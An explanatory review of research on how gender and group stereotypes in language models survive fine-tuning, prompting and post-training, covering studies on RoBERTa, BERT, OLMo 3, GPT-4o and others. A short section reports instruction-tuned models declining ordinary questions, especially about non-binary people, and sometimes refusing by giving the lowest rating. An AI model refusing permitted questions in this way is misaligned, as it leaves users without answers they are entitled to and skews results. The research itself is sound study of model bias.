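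Researchers could test this directly on text with small models like those trained for BabyLM, which take little compute to train. They would train the same model on random subsets of different sizes, for the same number of steps and with several seeds. Zheng and colleagues came close when they trained on 5% of Wikipedia and on all of it, but they aimed to compare ways of editing the text.

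## Do stereotypes from pretraining survive fine-tuning for a specific task?

Pretrained stereotypes often make little difference after task fine-tuning, because the model learns similar ones from the task's own data. The pretrained stereotypes can survive when the fine-tuning data contain no examples that would correct them. They also remain when developers adapt a model by prompting it, which leaves its parameters unchanged.

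*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the claim that stereotypes acquired in pretraining carry over into the fine-tuned model's behaviour. A weaker version is that the pretrained model mostly determines the harm. If the hypothesis is right, reducing a model's stereotypes before fine-tuning should make it fairer afterwards. If its behaviour stays the same, the stereotypes must have come from a source other than pretraining.

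A correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning is weak evidence that stereotypes from pretraining survive. The pretraining corpus and the task data often both come from the web, where most of the nurses described are women, so a model could learn the same stereotype from either.

### Guessing an occupation from a biography

Much of the evidence comes from a task introduced in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019). The researchers used Common Crawl to collect 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. Each biography opens by naming the person's job, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They removed that sentence and had a classifier predict the job from the rest, which in Nancy's case included her degree and her experience in patient support. In a second version, they also deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

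They measured bias separately for each occupation:

gap = share of women classified correctly − share of men classified correctly

Suppose 15% of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 60% of the women and 75% of the men as surgeons. The gap, women's rate minus men's, is −15 percentage points, and only 12% of the surgeons it recognises are women. A recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

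De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap closely follows women's share of each occupation. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.86 across three kinds of classifier, and it was still 0.71 to 0.74 without names and pronouns.

Other words can reveal gender. Suppose "mother" appears in 20% of women's biographies and 2% of men's, whatever their job. If women are 90% of nurses and 15% of surgeons, the word appears in 18.2% of nurses' biographies but only 4.7% of surgeons'. The classifier learns that "mother" raises the odds of "nurse" over "surgeon" almost fourfold, so it is more likely to mistake a surgeon for a nurse if her biography calls her a mother.

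One of the three classifiers had no pretraining, and its only input was which words a biography contains. Its gender gaps followed the share of women in each occupation as closely as the other classifiers' gaps did. So bias in a biography classifier is not by itself evidence that a stereotype survived from pretraining.

### Changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the biographies without pronouns. Before fine-tuning, they measured its gender associations with Kurita and colleagues' pronoun score, using five sentence patterns such as "she applied for the position of nurse". After fine-tuning, they divided the share of women the model classified correctly by the share of men it classified correctly.

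They also fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They looked at harmless comments that the model flags as toxic because they use a word for a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". To measure the bias from pretraining, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about each of 50 such groups and scored how negative the completions were.

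The researchers then altered the model before fine-tuning. In some runs they added random noise to its word embeddings. In others they used SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in the embeddings that encode gender and subtracts them. The most drastic change was to discard the pretraining and start from random parameters.

The table compares each altered model with the original RoBERTa on the biography task. A correlation near 1 means that the pattern of bias across occupations stayed the same.

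| Change before fine-tuning | Correlation of pronoun scores | Correlation of bias after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SentDebias, at high strength | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 |

The model without pretraining had no stereotypes to transfer, but it ended up with almost the same pattern of bias. It was less accurate, at 80.4% compared with 86.3%. Of the two kinds of noise, the one that disturbed the pronoun scores less changed the final bias more, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

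The gaps also stayed roughly the same size. After SentDebias, male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be recognised by the classifier.

Pretraining mattered somewhat more for the comments. Without pretraining, the correlation with the original pattern was 0.64. The typical bias was also a little smaller, but the strongest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

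These results show that the fine-tuning data are enough to produce the bias, but a pretrained stereotype might still do harm if the fine-tuning data were better.

### Separating pretrained bias from the fine-tuning data

In the original RoBERTa, pronoun scores and biography bias had a correlation of 0.43. Steed and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of this relationship the fine-tuning data could explain:

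log(women's share correct / men's share correct) = constant + a × pronoun score + b × women's share of the biographies

They also adjusted for the sentence pattern and, when combining several versions of the model, for the version. For the comments, they used the negativity of the completions and the share of each group's mentions that were in toxic comments.

| Task and models | Pretrained bias, on its own | Pretrained bias, with fine-tuning data included | Fine-tuning data |
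|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original RoBERTa | 0.043 | −0.068 | 0.485 |
| Biographies, all pretrained versions | | −0.018 | 0.633 |
| Comments, original RoBERTa | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Comments, all pretrained versions | | 0.376 | 0.626 |

For the biographies, adding women's share to the regression turns the coefficient on pretrained bias from positive to slightly negative and raises the proportion of variation explained from 3% to 50%. Across all the pretrained versions, a 10-point increase in women's share goes with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's correct classifications. Lowering the pronoun score by 0.3, about as much as SentDebias lowered it for nurses, goes with an increase of only 0.5% in that ratio.

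Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the relationship in both tasks, but their coefficients support this only for the biographies. For the comments, the coefficient on pretrained bias is about the same whether or not the regression includes the fine-tuning data, so both pretrained bias and the fine-tuning data seem to matter.

The regression is also less precise than it looks, because its 140 observations for the original RoBERTa are 28 occupations counted five times, once for each sentence pattern, with the same final bias each time. Women's share of the biographies for each occupation probably resembles their share of that occupation in the pretraining corpus, so what looks like an effect of the biographies could be something RoBERTa learned in pretraining. The run without pretraining is stronger evidence because it removes that possibility.

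### Balancing and deleting the fine-tuning data

To test whether women's share of the biographies causes the gaps, Steed and colleagues dropped biographies of the majority gender until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men. The bias hardly changed, and its correlation with the original pattern was 0.94.

This is puzzling, because in the invented example balancing would make "mother" equally common among nurses and surgeons, so the word would not help tell them apart. One possible explanation is that women and men in the same job describe different work. If female surgeons mention patient care more often, their biographies will look more like nurses' even in a balanced dataset. Another is that RoBERTa learned to associate words such as "mother" with nursing during pretraining, which would be a form of bias transfer.

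An experiment on the comments gives clearer support for transfer. The researchers deleted every comment that mentioned one of the groups and fine-tuned on the rest. In models without pretraining, the original pattern of bias disappeared, with a correlation of 0.09. In pretrained RoBERTa it survived, with a correlation of 0.93. The fine-tuning data no longer contained the word "gay", so the model must have relied on what it had learned about the word during pretraining.

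Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT. They used the same two tasks, added noise to the embeddings, and tried fine-tuning a model that had not been pretrained. Again, changing the model before fine-tuning had little effect, and the fine-tuning data had more weight in the regression. Balancing the biographies did not help either, although they write in their abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a significant effect.

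Their main addition was to delete more of the words that reveal gender from the biographies. They searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" and "she", checked them by hand, and removed the top 75. The bias then fell for every occupation in pretrained BERT and almost vanished in the model without pretraining.

They also scored every word by how far it lies toward the female side of a set of word vectors. The average score of a biography's words identified the person's gender with 96% accuracy, and deleting the high-scoring words reduced the bias about as much as deleting the 75 words did.

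This remedy is useful, but it does not show where the bias came from. A classifier that never receives the word "mother" cannot apply an association with it, whether that association came from pretraining or fine-tuning. The remaining difference between the two models does suggest that pretraining contributed to the bias.

### When a change made before fine-tuning lasts

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about reducing bias early. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a bias-reduction method, then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned it again on other data without one.

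For the biographies, the first stage used adversarial training. The researchers trained a second classifier to detect gender from RoBERTa's internal activity, and adjusted RoBERTa to make that classifier fail. They used half of the biographies for each stage.

| Training | Average gap between women and men |
|---|---|
| Second half only | 13.8 points |
| Both halves, no bias reduction | 12.6 points |
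| Both halves, bias reduction in the first stage | 12.0 points |
| Second half only, with bias reduction | 9.6 points |

Two-thirds of the improvement from 13.8 to 12.0 points also occurred when the first stage did nothing to reduce bias. The remaining 0.6 points are about as large as the variation between runs, so the biography results are weak evidence that bias reduction carries over.

The results for hate speech are stronger. The first stage of training penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim" when it classified a post. On a large set of test sentences about different groups, a measure of unequal false alarms was 10.0 with this penalty, compared with 17.7 for the same two-stage training without it. Reducing bias directly in the final stage worked better, with a score of 4.8.

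The bias reduction did not always help when the second task was different. A model trained on biographies and then on pronoun resolution had a WinoBias gap of 10.5 points, or 9.3 with bias reduction in the first stage. A model that skipped the biographies had a gap of 8.0.

Jin and colleagues' result conflicts less with Steed and colleagues' than it seems to. The penalty for hate speech taught RoBERTa not to use certain words in classification, and the next task required the same. SentDebias, however, altered associations that the biography classifier may hardly have used. Jin and colleagues also changed the model in an extra round of fine-tuning, so their study shows that an early remedy can last but does not directly show that stereotypes from pretraining do.

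### Biases that persist in image models

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether bias survives fine-tuning, but they used image classifiers. They pretrained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of women only, half of them old and half young. The fine-tuned model was still more likely to call men old and women young.

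They explain this with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. For each example, training changes the weights by an amount proportional to:

(prediction − correct label) × feature values

Fine-tuning doesn't change a feature's weight if the feature is zero in every example. A classifier that had learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity would keep that weight if no fine-tuning comment contained the word. RoBERTa is far more complicated, because changing its shared parameters can also affect words absent from the data, but the example fits what happened when Steed and colleagues deleted the comments.

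Salman and colleagues also planted an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some pictures of dogs during pretraining. The square still affected the model's answers after fine-tuning on pictures without it. When they instead spread the square evenly across the classes in the fine-tuning data, retraining the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer left some of it.

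### What might reconcile the results

The amount of fine-tuning data is one likely reason for the disagreement. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one image model to classify gender and others on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned them all to recognise 11 facial features. After fine-tuning on 1,024 images, the gender-trained model was more biased than the others on only four of the 11 features. The difference disappeared after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

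The pretrained bias lasted longer when the feature was hard to see and when it was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data. Small changes to those data reduced the bias. When women's share of the faces with bags under the eyes rose from 20% to 30%, the gender gap in false alarm rates fell from 46 to 27 points, with no loss on the researchers' measure of performance.

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on roughly 300,000 biographies. The numbers for images don't apply directly to text, but that many biographies could plausibly have overridden whatever the model had learned about women and men at work. A company that fine-tunes on 500 labelled job applications could get a different result.

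Wang and Russakovsky suggest that frozen layers explain why Salman and colleagues found that bias persisted more. That can only be part of the explanation, because the model fine-tuned only on photographs of women stayed biased even when the whole network was retrained. Retraining the whole network seems to remove a bias reliably only if the fine-tuning data include examples that contradict it.

Freezing has less predictable effects in text. Jin and colleagues expected it to preserve their bias reduction, but it did so in only one of three comparisons. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on crude clues. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) found that updating only a small set of added parameters could produce less political bias in summaries than updating the whole model. In that study, adapting the models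 generally made their summaries more left-leaning, so fine-tuning can also add bias.

The type of bias probably also matters. A model's tendency to expect "she" after "nurse" has little direct bearing on a biography with no pronouns, while a negative association with "gay" is directly relevant to judging whether a comment is toxic. This may be why pretrained bias had a larger coefficient in the toxicity task. Tasks that require writing may leave more room for old associations. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) followed associations between names and nationalities into models fine-tuned to summarise text. Changes to the fine-tuning could reduce the number of invented facts, but not the types of bias that appeared.

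A pretrained model's bias score is not a good predictor of its bias after fine-tuning. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied models that match images with text, comparing gaps between women and men, and between people with lighter and darker skin, before and after the models were adapted to new tasks. Models with larger gaps before adaptation did not reliably have larger gaps afterward.

### Adapting a model with a prompt

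Many developers no longer fine-tune a model for each task. Instead, they describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so no new training could override a stereotype.

*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral. The researchers used WinoBias sentences, in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. They first compared the probabilities each model gave to the two occupations as continuations of the text. Then they asked the model which occupation the pronoun referred to in a multiple-choice prompt, with "Unknown" as a third option.

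Each occupation's score was how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Across 40 occupations, the scores from the two tests had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The correlation was still at least 0.92 when the prompt asked the model to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny.

The correlation shows that the same occupations remained the most male and the most female, but the size of the bias sometimes changed greatly. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, ignoring direction.

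| Model | Pronoun ambiguous: probabilities | Pronoun ambiguous: prompt | Pronoun clear: probabilities | Pronoun clear: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0 | 48.7 | 27.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4 | 17.1 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 39.7 | 45.4 | 19.2 | 11.0 |

The prompt removed about three-quarters of Llama 3 8B's bias in sentences with a right answer, but none of it in ambiguous ones. The table leaves out Mistral because the paper lists identical prompted results for it and Llama 3 8B, which is almost certainly a copying error.

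A high correlation is also much less surprising here than after fine-tuning, because both tests use the same model, the same sentences and nearly the same question. The tests show that the bias does not depend on one way of asking the question, but they do not show that it would carry over to a different task, such as ranking job applicants.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Bias after Prompting*. They found correlations of at least 0.96 in base versions of Mistral and Falcon, so the result does not depend on instruction tuning. On questions about other groups, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. They state that they make no claim about causes.

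They also tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. Asking Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality lowered its average bias only from 27.8 to 25.8 points. Giving it 100 worked examples that went against the stereotype, concentrated on the most biased occupations, lowered the bias to 15.1. Asking the model to explain or reconsider its answers slightly increased the bias.

Two methods had a larger effect. The first asks the model with neutral placeholders in place of the occupations, then asks again with the original words. It cut Llama 3 8B's bias to 5.7 points and the correlation to 0.69, but in the other three models the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above. The second states the opposite of the stereotype in the prompt, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. This cut the bias to 9.3 points and reversed its pattern, with a correlation of −0.47. A stronger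 version, which made the claim about "all" flutists and drummers, reversed the pattern in three of the four models but made Llama 3 8B much less accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype.

To show that the stereotype in a model causes the bias in its answers, researchers would have to weaken the stereotype and see whether the bias shrinks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) did this with large language models. Reducing their internal gender bias was associated with fairer results in many of the tasks tested, but the benefit depended on the model, and larger reductions did not always bring larger benefits.

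## What do instruction tuning and preference training change?

Post-training tends to make a model include more women in its stories about workers, even in some jobs that men dominate. It has much less effect on how jobs rank by their share of women, so nurses are still among the most likely to be women and carpenters among the least likely. The increase in women also depends on the task. GPT-4o favours women in stories about workers but hardly ever makes a talking animal female.

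### OLMo 3 from base model to assistant

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak used four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to generate 19,200 short life stories about workers in 15 occupations. The checkpoints were the base model and the versions saved after each stage of post-training. In half of the prompts, the researchers stated the worker's gender. In the other half, they instructed the model to fill in missing details, "for example: name, gender, ethnicity". They also specified in every prompt whether the worker had attended university.

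When the prompt left the gender open, a second language model labelled the worker in each story as male, female or neither. On the stories with a stated gender, 90.5% of its labels were correct. The researchers dropped the stories labelled "neither" and fitted a regression:

log-odds of a woman = constant + training stage + occupation + education + temperature

The split between the stage term and the occupation terms resembles the earlier one between base-rate skew and association. The stage term shifts every occupation by the same amount, so it measures a change in skew, while the occupation terms measure association.

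| Compared with | Odds of a woman multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Base model: after instruction tuning | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) |
| Base model: after preference training | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) |
| Base model: after reinforcement learning | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) |
| Artist: secretary | 8.21 |
| Artist: nurse | 7.40 |
| Artist: engineer | 0.23 |
| Artist: mechanic | 0.016 |
| Artist: carpenter | 0.006 |

Multiplying the odds that a worker is a woman by 3.14 raises women's share of an evenly split job from 50% to 76%, but a share of 1% only to 3%. The odds for nurses are more than a thousand times those for carpenters, so tripling the odds in every job leaves carpenters almost entirely male. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the models portrayed workers as women more often than in US labour statistics for 2025, and the gap grew at each stage of training.

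Most of the rise came during instruction tuning. Preference training then multiplied the odds by 1.20, and reinforcement learning by a further 1.13. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets overlap widely, so the increases after instruction tuning are uncertain.

The first jump, a factor of 2.31, combines the effects of training and a new prompt. The researchers gave the base model a first-person introduction to continue, which ended with words such as "The carpenter is", but gave the three later checkpoints an instruction.

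The regression also assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every job, so it can't show whether the stereotypes grew weaker or stronger. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the stereotypes persisted, based on the fact that carpenters and mechanics stayed the least likely to be women. The ranking did persist, but the gaps between jobs could have changed.

### What changes when the prompt states the gender

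Even if a model wrote about women and men equally often, it might write about them differently, so the researchers also measured how much the stories from a single prompt differed in content. They turned each story into a vector and averaged the distances between the vectors. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with the last column calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Checkpoint | Change in variety, men | Change in variety, women | Women's variety minus men's |
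|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | | +0.23 |
| Instruction tuning | +0.99 | +0.27 | −0.50 |
| Preference training | +0.69 | +0.03 | −0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.84 | +0.13 | −0.49 |

All the changes are relative to the base model, and the last two for women are too small to distinguish from zero. The stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men in the base model, but clearly less varied after post-training.

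This reversal did not occur when the model chose the gender itself. Perhaps a prompt about a female mechanic leads the tuned model to write the same story each time, about a woman who proves herself in a man's trade. If so, the loss of variety should be greatest in male-dominated jobs. The researchers could check this by analysing each occupation separately. Or the tuned model may give its female characters the same few names, which would also bring the vectors closer together.

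The stories also became less positive in tone, but the drop was smaller for women. By the last stage, the tone score had fallen by 1.23 standard deviations for women and 1.63 for men, so the changes from post-training were not worse for women on every measure.

Occupation mattered far more than gender for how favourably the stories portrayed someone's social standing. Teachers scored highest and mechanics lowest, a gap of 2.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 between women and men in the base model. University graduates scored 0.54 higher than other workers.

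Other assistants also write differently depending on the gender given in the prompt. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda et al., 2026) collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, each written for a son or a daughter. Stories for sons contained 8.5% more words about agency (such as acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and relationships) than stories for daughters. Words for assertiveness were 18.9% more frequent. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance shifted toward agency for sons, although the shift in Mistral 7B could be due to chance.

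These percentages amount to a small difference in any one story. In a story of 150 words, the average number of agency words rises from about 4.8 to 5.2. A parent would not notice this in a single story, though a child who hears hundreds of them might still absorb the pattern. The study did not compare the assistants with their base models, so it doesn't show which stage of training produced the difference.

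### Looking for the cause in the training data

OLMo 3's instruction data are public, so Gadhia and colleagues could check whether they mention women more often than men. The roughly 2.1 million examples contain 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. Instruction tuning, like pretraining, pushes a model toward the proportions in its examples. A model that copied this balance would make about 52% of its characters women. This surplus is far too small to explain odds that more than doubled.

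The researchers also classified the gender of the people mentioned with each of the 15 occupations. Most occupations appeared mainly with men, which should have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

The examples that probably matter most are answers containing an invented person whose gender the user didn't specify, and neither count measures these. The occupation mentions were labelled from users' requests alone, but developers usually train a model to predict only the answers. The word count also includes a lot of unrelated material. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 302,000 examples from general conversations in the data, but also 228,000 of using software tools and 186,000 of programming in Python. A small group of character sketches could be mostly about women without changing the totals much.

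The audit also leaves out part of the training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, instruction tuning for this model started from another version that had already been trained to write out its reasoning. Some of the shift may have come from that version's training data.

The extra women plausibly come from text written by other assistants. OLMo 3's instruction data includes answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 favours women in stories about workers, as the related GPT-4o does, OLMo 3 could have learned to do the same from those answers. This would not explain how the tendency first arose.

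The older OLMo 7B wrote about women more often after instruction tuning. Thaler and colleagues suggest this may be because its instruction data was more balanced than Dolma, associating occupations with men 61% of the time and with women 39%. But they also report that the tuned model over-represented women, so copying the balance of the instruction data does not fully explain this change either.

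Unlike instruction tuning, preference training teaches a model from the contrast between an accepted answer and a rejected one. In OLMo 7B's preference data, the accepted answers leaned male by 12.8% and the rejected ones by 20.4%. Because the accepted answers lean less male, training on such pairs can make a model write about women more often, even though both sets favour men.

DPO can also turn a slight preference into a large change. Suppose each pair contains two equally good stories, one about a woman and one about a man, and the story about the woman wins with probability p. If training runs until it fits these preferences exactly, then:

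new odds of a woman = old odds × [p / (1 − p)] ^ (1/β)

The setting β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and a common value is 0.1. With that value, women would need to be preferred in only 50.5% of the pairs to raise the odds by a factor of about 1.2, as happened in OLMo 3. Real training stops before it reaches the limit this calculation assumes, so the preference would have to be somewhat stronger, but a simple word count could still miss it. Gadhia and colleagues did not audit OLMo 3's preference data, which contain about 150,000 pairs.

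Post-training may also exaggerate whatever the model already favours. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked the same four checkpoints 4,442 open questions, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. The base model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time on 17.8% of the questions. That share rose to 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

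The base model already portrayed most kinds of workers as women more often than the labour statistics would suggest. If it also did so more than half the time, this narrowing would raise women's share further. The narrowing would also explain why the odds kept rising during reinforcement learning on tasks that have little to do with gender. The effect of temperature is consistent with this explanation, since lowering the temperature makes the likelier gender even more likely, and the odds of a worker being a woman were about 2.5 times as high at the lowest setting as at the highest.

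Narrowing can be only part of the explanation, because it should make carpenters and mechanics even more likely to be men, while Gadhia and colleagues describe a rise in women across occupations. Vo and colleagues also searched the instruction data for examples that might have taught the model its repeated answers, and found a clear source for only a small fraction of those answers. The cause of the gender shift may be similarly spread across many examples.

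Some researchers suspect that developers deliberately correct for the shortage of women in older text. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without instruction tuning or preference training, made 82% of its main characters men, whereas GPT-4o mostly writes about women. But the two models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison is weak evidence about post-training and doesn't show what developers intended. Nothing in the published audit of OLMo 3's data points to a deliberate correction.

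### Why two base models lean in opposite directions

The base version of OLMo 7B wrote about women less often than either Dolma or US labour statistics would suggest. The base version of OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than the labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers chose their 15, so the choice of occupations can't explain the conflicting results.

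| | OLMo 7B base | OLMo 3 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | unfinished sentence about a worker | introduction to a life story |
| Mentions gender | no | yes, as a detail to fill in |
| How researchers identified gender | lists of gendered words | a classifier that also uses names |
| Texts left out | those with words of both genders or neither | those labelled "neither" |

The prompts are the most obvious difference. "On a typical day, the plumber" could open almost any kind of text, and the plumber's gender appears only if the model writes "he" or "she". The OLMo 3 prompt mentions gender and ethnicity and includes a request for aspirations, challenges and a realistic personal journey. A base model continues a text in the style of its opening, and text that begins like the OLMo 3 prompt may contain more women than text that begins with an ordinary sentence about a plumber.

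The word lists could also affect the result, because Thaler and colleagues discarded stories that contained words of both genders. They would have discarded a story about a woman and her husband, while the classifier could count it as a story about a woman. The same is true of stories about a man and his wife, so this would distort the result only if such stories were more common for one gender.

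The two base models also learned from different text. After its main pretraining, OLMo 3 was trained more briefly on 100 billion tokens to prepare it for later tuning. *Olmo 3* reports that about 6% of this text was instruction data and about 8% was worked-out reasoning, some of it from Google's Gemini and other AI models. OLMo 3's base model had therefore already learned from text by assistants. This stage could plausibly have changed the balance of women and men in its stories, since fewer than 20 steps of late training were enough to do so for a model in the Alicante experiment.

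Neither study gave both prompts to both base models, which would have been an easy way to separate these explanations. Both teams also prompted the base model differently from its post-trained versions, so their shared finding that post-training raises women's share is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The same assistant can lean either way

Chen and colleagues asked ten assistants for the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation and a full name. They collected 75 openings for each of 106 occupations and identified gender from the names. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in five. The men's share was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics, depending on the model.

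The order of the occupations still resembled people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.57 between GPT-4o's ranking and the ratings, so the model put about 78% of pairs of jobs in the same order as the ratings did. All ten models matched the ratings more closely than they matched labour statistics. This comparison somewhat favoured the ratings, however, because the statistics combine jobs such as "writer" and "author" that the ratings keep separate.

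The results are very different for stories about animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six assistants to continue a story in which a bear, a rabbit or another animal says it must go somewhere. Of the 23,800 stories, 40.6% used masculine pronouns for the animal and 2.2% used feminine ones. The rest used "it" or repeated the animal's name. Readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, had earlier completed a nearly identical story. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

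| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human readers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

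GPT-4o favours women when it invents a worker and men when it assigns a gender to an animal. OLMo 3's lean also reverses, since its tuned versions favoured women in most of the life stories. Neither model therefore leans consistently toward one gender.

Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender makes the bias worse because it leaves almost no female characters. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, yet its split between masculine and feminine animals was close to the human readers' split. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often and had almost no feminine animals. Neutral wording reduces the number of female characters, but it doesn't explain why most of the characters given a gender are male.

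The writers of children's books are a more likely source of that pattern. An earlier survey of 300 popular books, described in a University of Washington (2026) news release, found that most of the common animals were usually male, with cats, ducks and birds as exceptions. Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers may also have tested their models on stories about doctors and nurses without considering stories about bears. However, they tested no base models, so they could not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

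The scripts and other media that models write also lean male. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* covers 22 jobs and household tasks in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It found a shift toward men in narratives about cooking and similar tasks. Across five general-purpose models, direct answers about who performs the jobs and tasks averaged 44% male, while the films, podcasts and other media the models wrote averaged 66%. Studies of real film and television put men at about 75%, so the models may have learned screenwriters' habits as well as the facts about who does what.

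In English prompts about countries other than the United States, the shift was small and not statistically significant. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba prompts as in English prompts about the same country, but there was no shift in Hausa. A developer who tested only in English would miss most of this bias.

One model, UlizaLlama3, shifted toward women instead. Its developers fine-tuned this Swahili model on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built on a similar base, shifted toward men. This is only one comparison, and the shift toward women was barely significant, but it suggests that the people in the fine-tuning data can influence the direction of the shift.

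Telling the models to avoid the bias worked badly. When the prompt asked for balanced representation, every model except UlizaLlama3 overcorrected toward women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation between its outputs and people's views of who performs each role fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Asking for realistic demographics avoided this but did not reliably improve the match with people's views.

### Declining to answer

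A model can also avoid a stereotype by giving no answer. *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025) observes that early models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, while modern ones refuse to answer. Hafner considers such fixes superficial because the model's underlying associations remain.

*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) examined the probabilities that 16 models gave to different continuations. After "The person that has testosterone is", the models strongly favoured "a man". Llama and Mistral models often gave "nonbinary" or "genderqueer" a lower probability than random words such as "windshield". The models also linked transgender and gender-diverse people more strongly with mental illness than with physical illness. Hafner adds that larger models represented gender as more rigidly binary.

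These results show that a model's probabilities can contain harmful associations, but they don't show how post-training affected them. The tested models included GPT-2, which had no post-training, and Hafner reports no comparison of the same model before and after it. The remark about refusals is an observation with no count of how often they occur.

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 16 models how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a feature such as a chiseled jawline. Several instruction-tuned models declined to rate some features, mostly when asked about a non-binary person, but their base versions hardly ever declined.

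Some of the refusals were reasonable, such as the reply that non-binary people can have any eye shape. But some models refused by giving the lowest rating, which a program would record as a claim that non-binary people rarely have the feature. The uneven refusals also mean that someone who asks about non-binary people gets fewer answers.

Wan and colleagues found that when the models did give ratings, instruction tuning generally brought those ratings closer to the average ratings of 304 Americans, but it did not consistently improve the order in which the models ranked the features. This is another case where post-training changed the level of the answers more than their pattern.

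### Does post-training correct the bias or only its expression?

The strongest reason to doubt that post-training corrects stereotypes is that the order of occupations survives it. Another is that models trained on human feedback remain prejudiced about dialect. Vo and colleagues found more general evidence by rephrasing their questions as everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Preferences that survived rephrasing rose only from 9.8% of the questions in the base model to 12.6% at the end of post-training, while preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. If the same is true of gender, much of what post-training adds will disappear when the user asks for something slightly different, as the stories about animals suggest.

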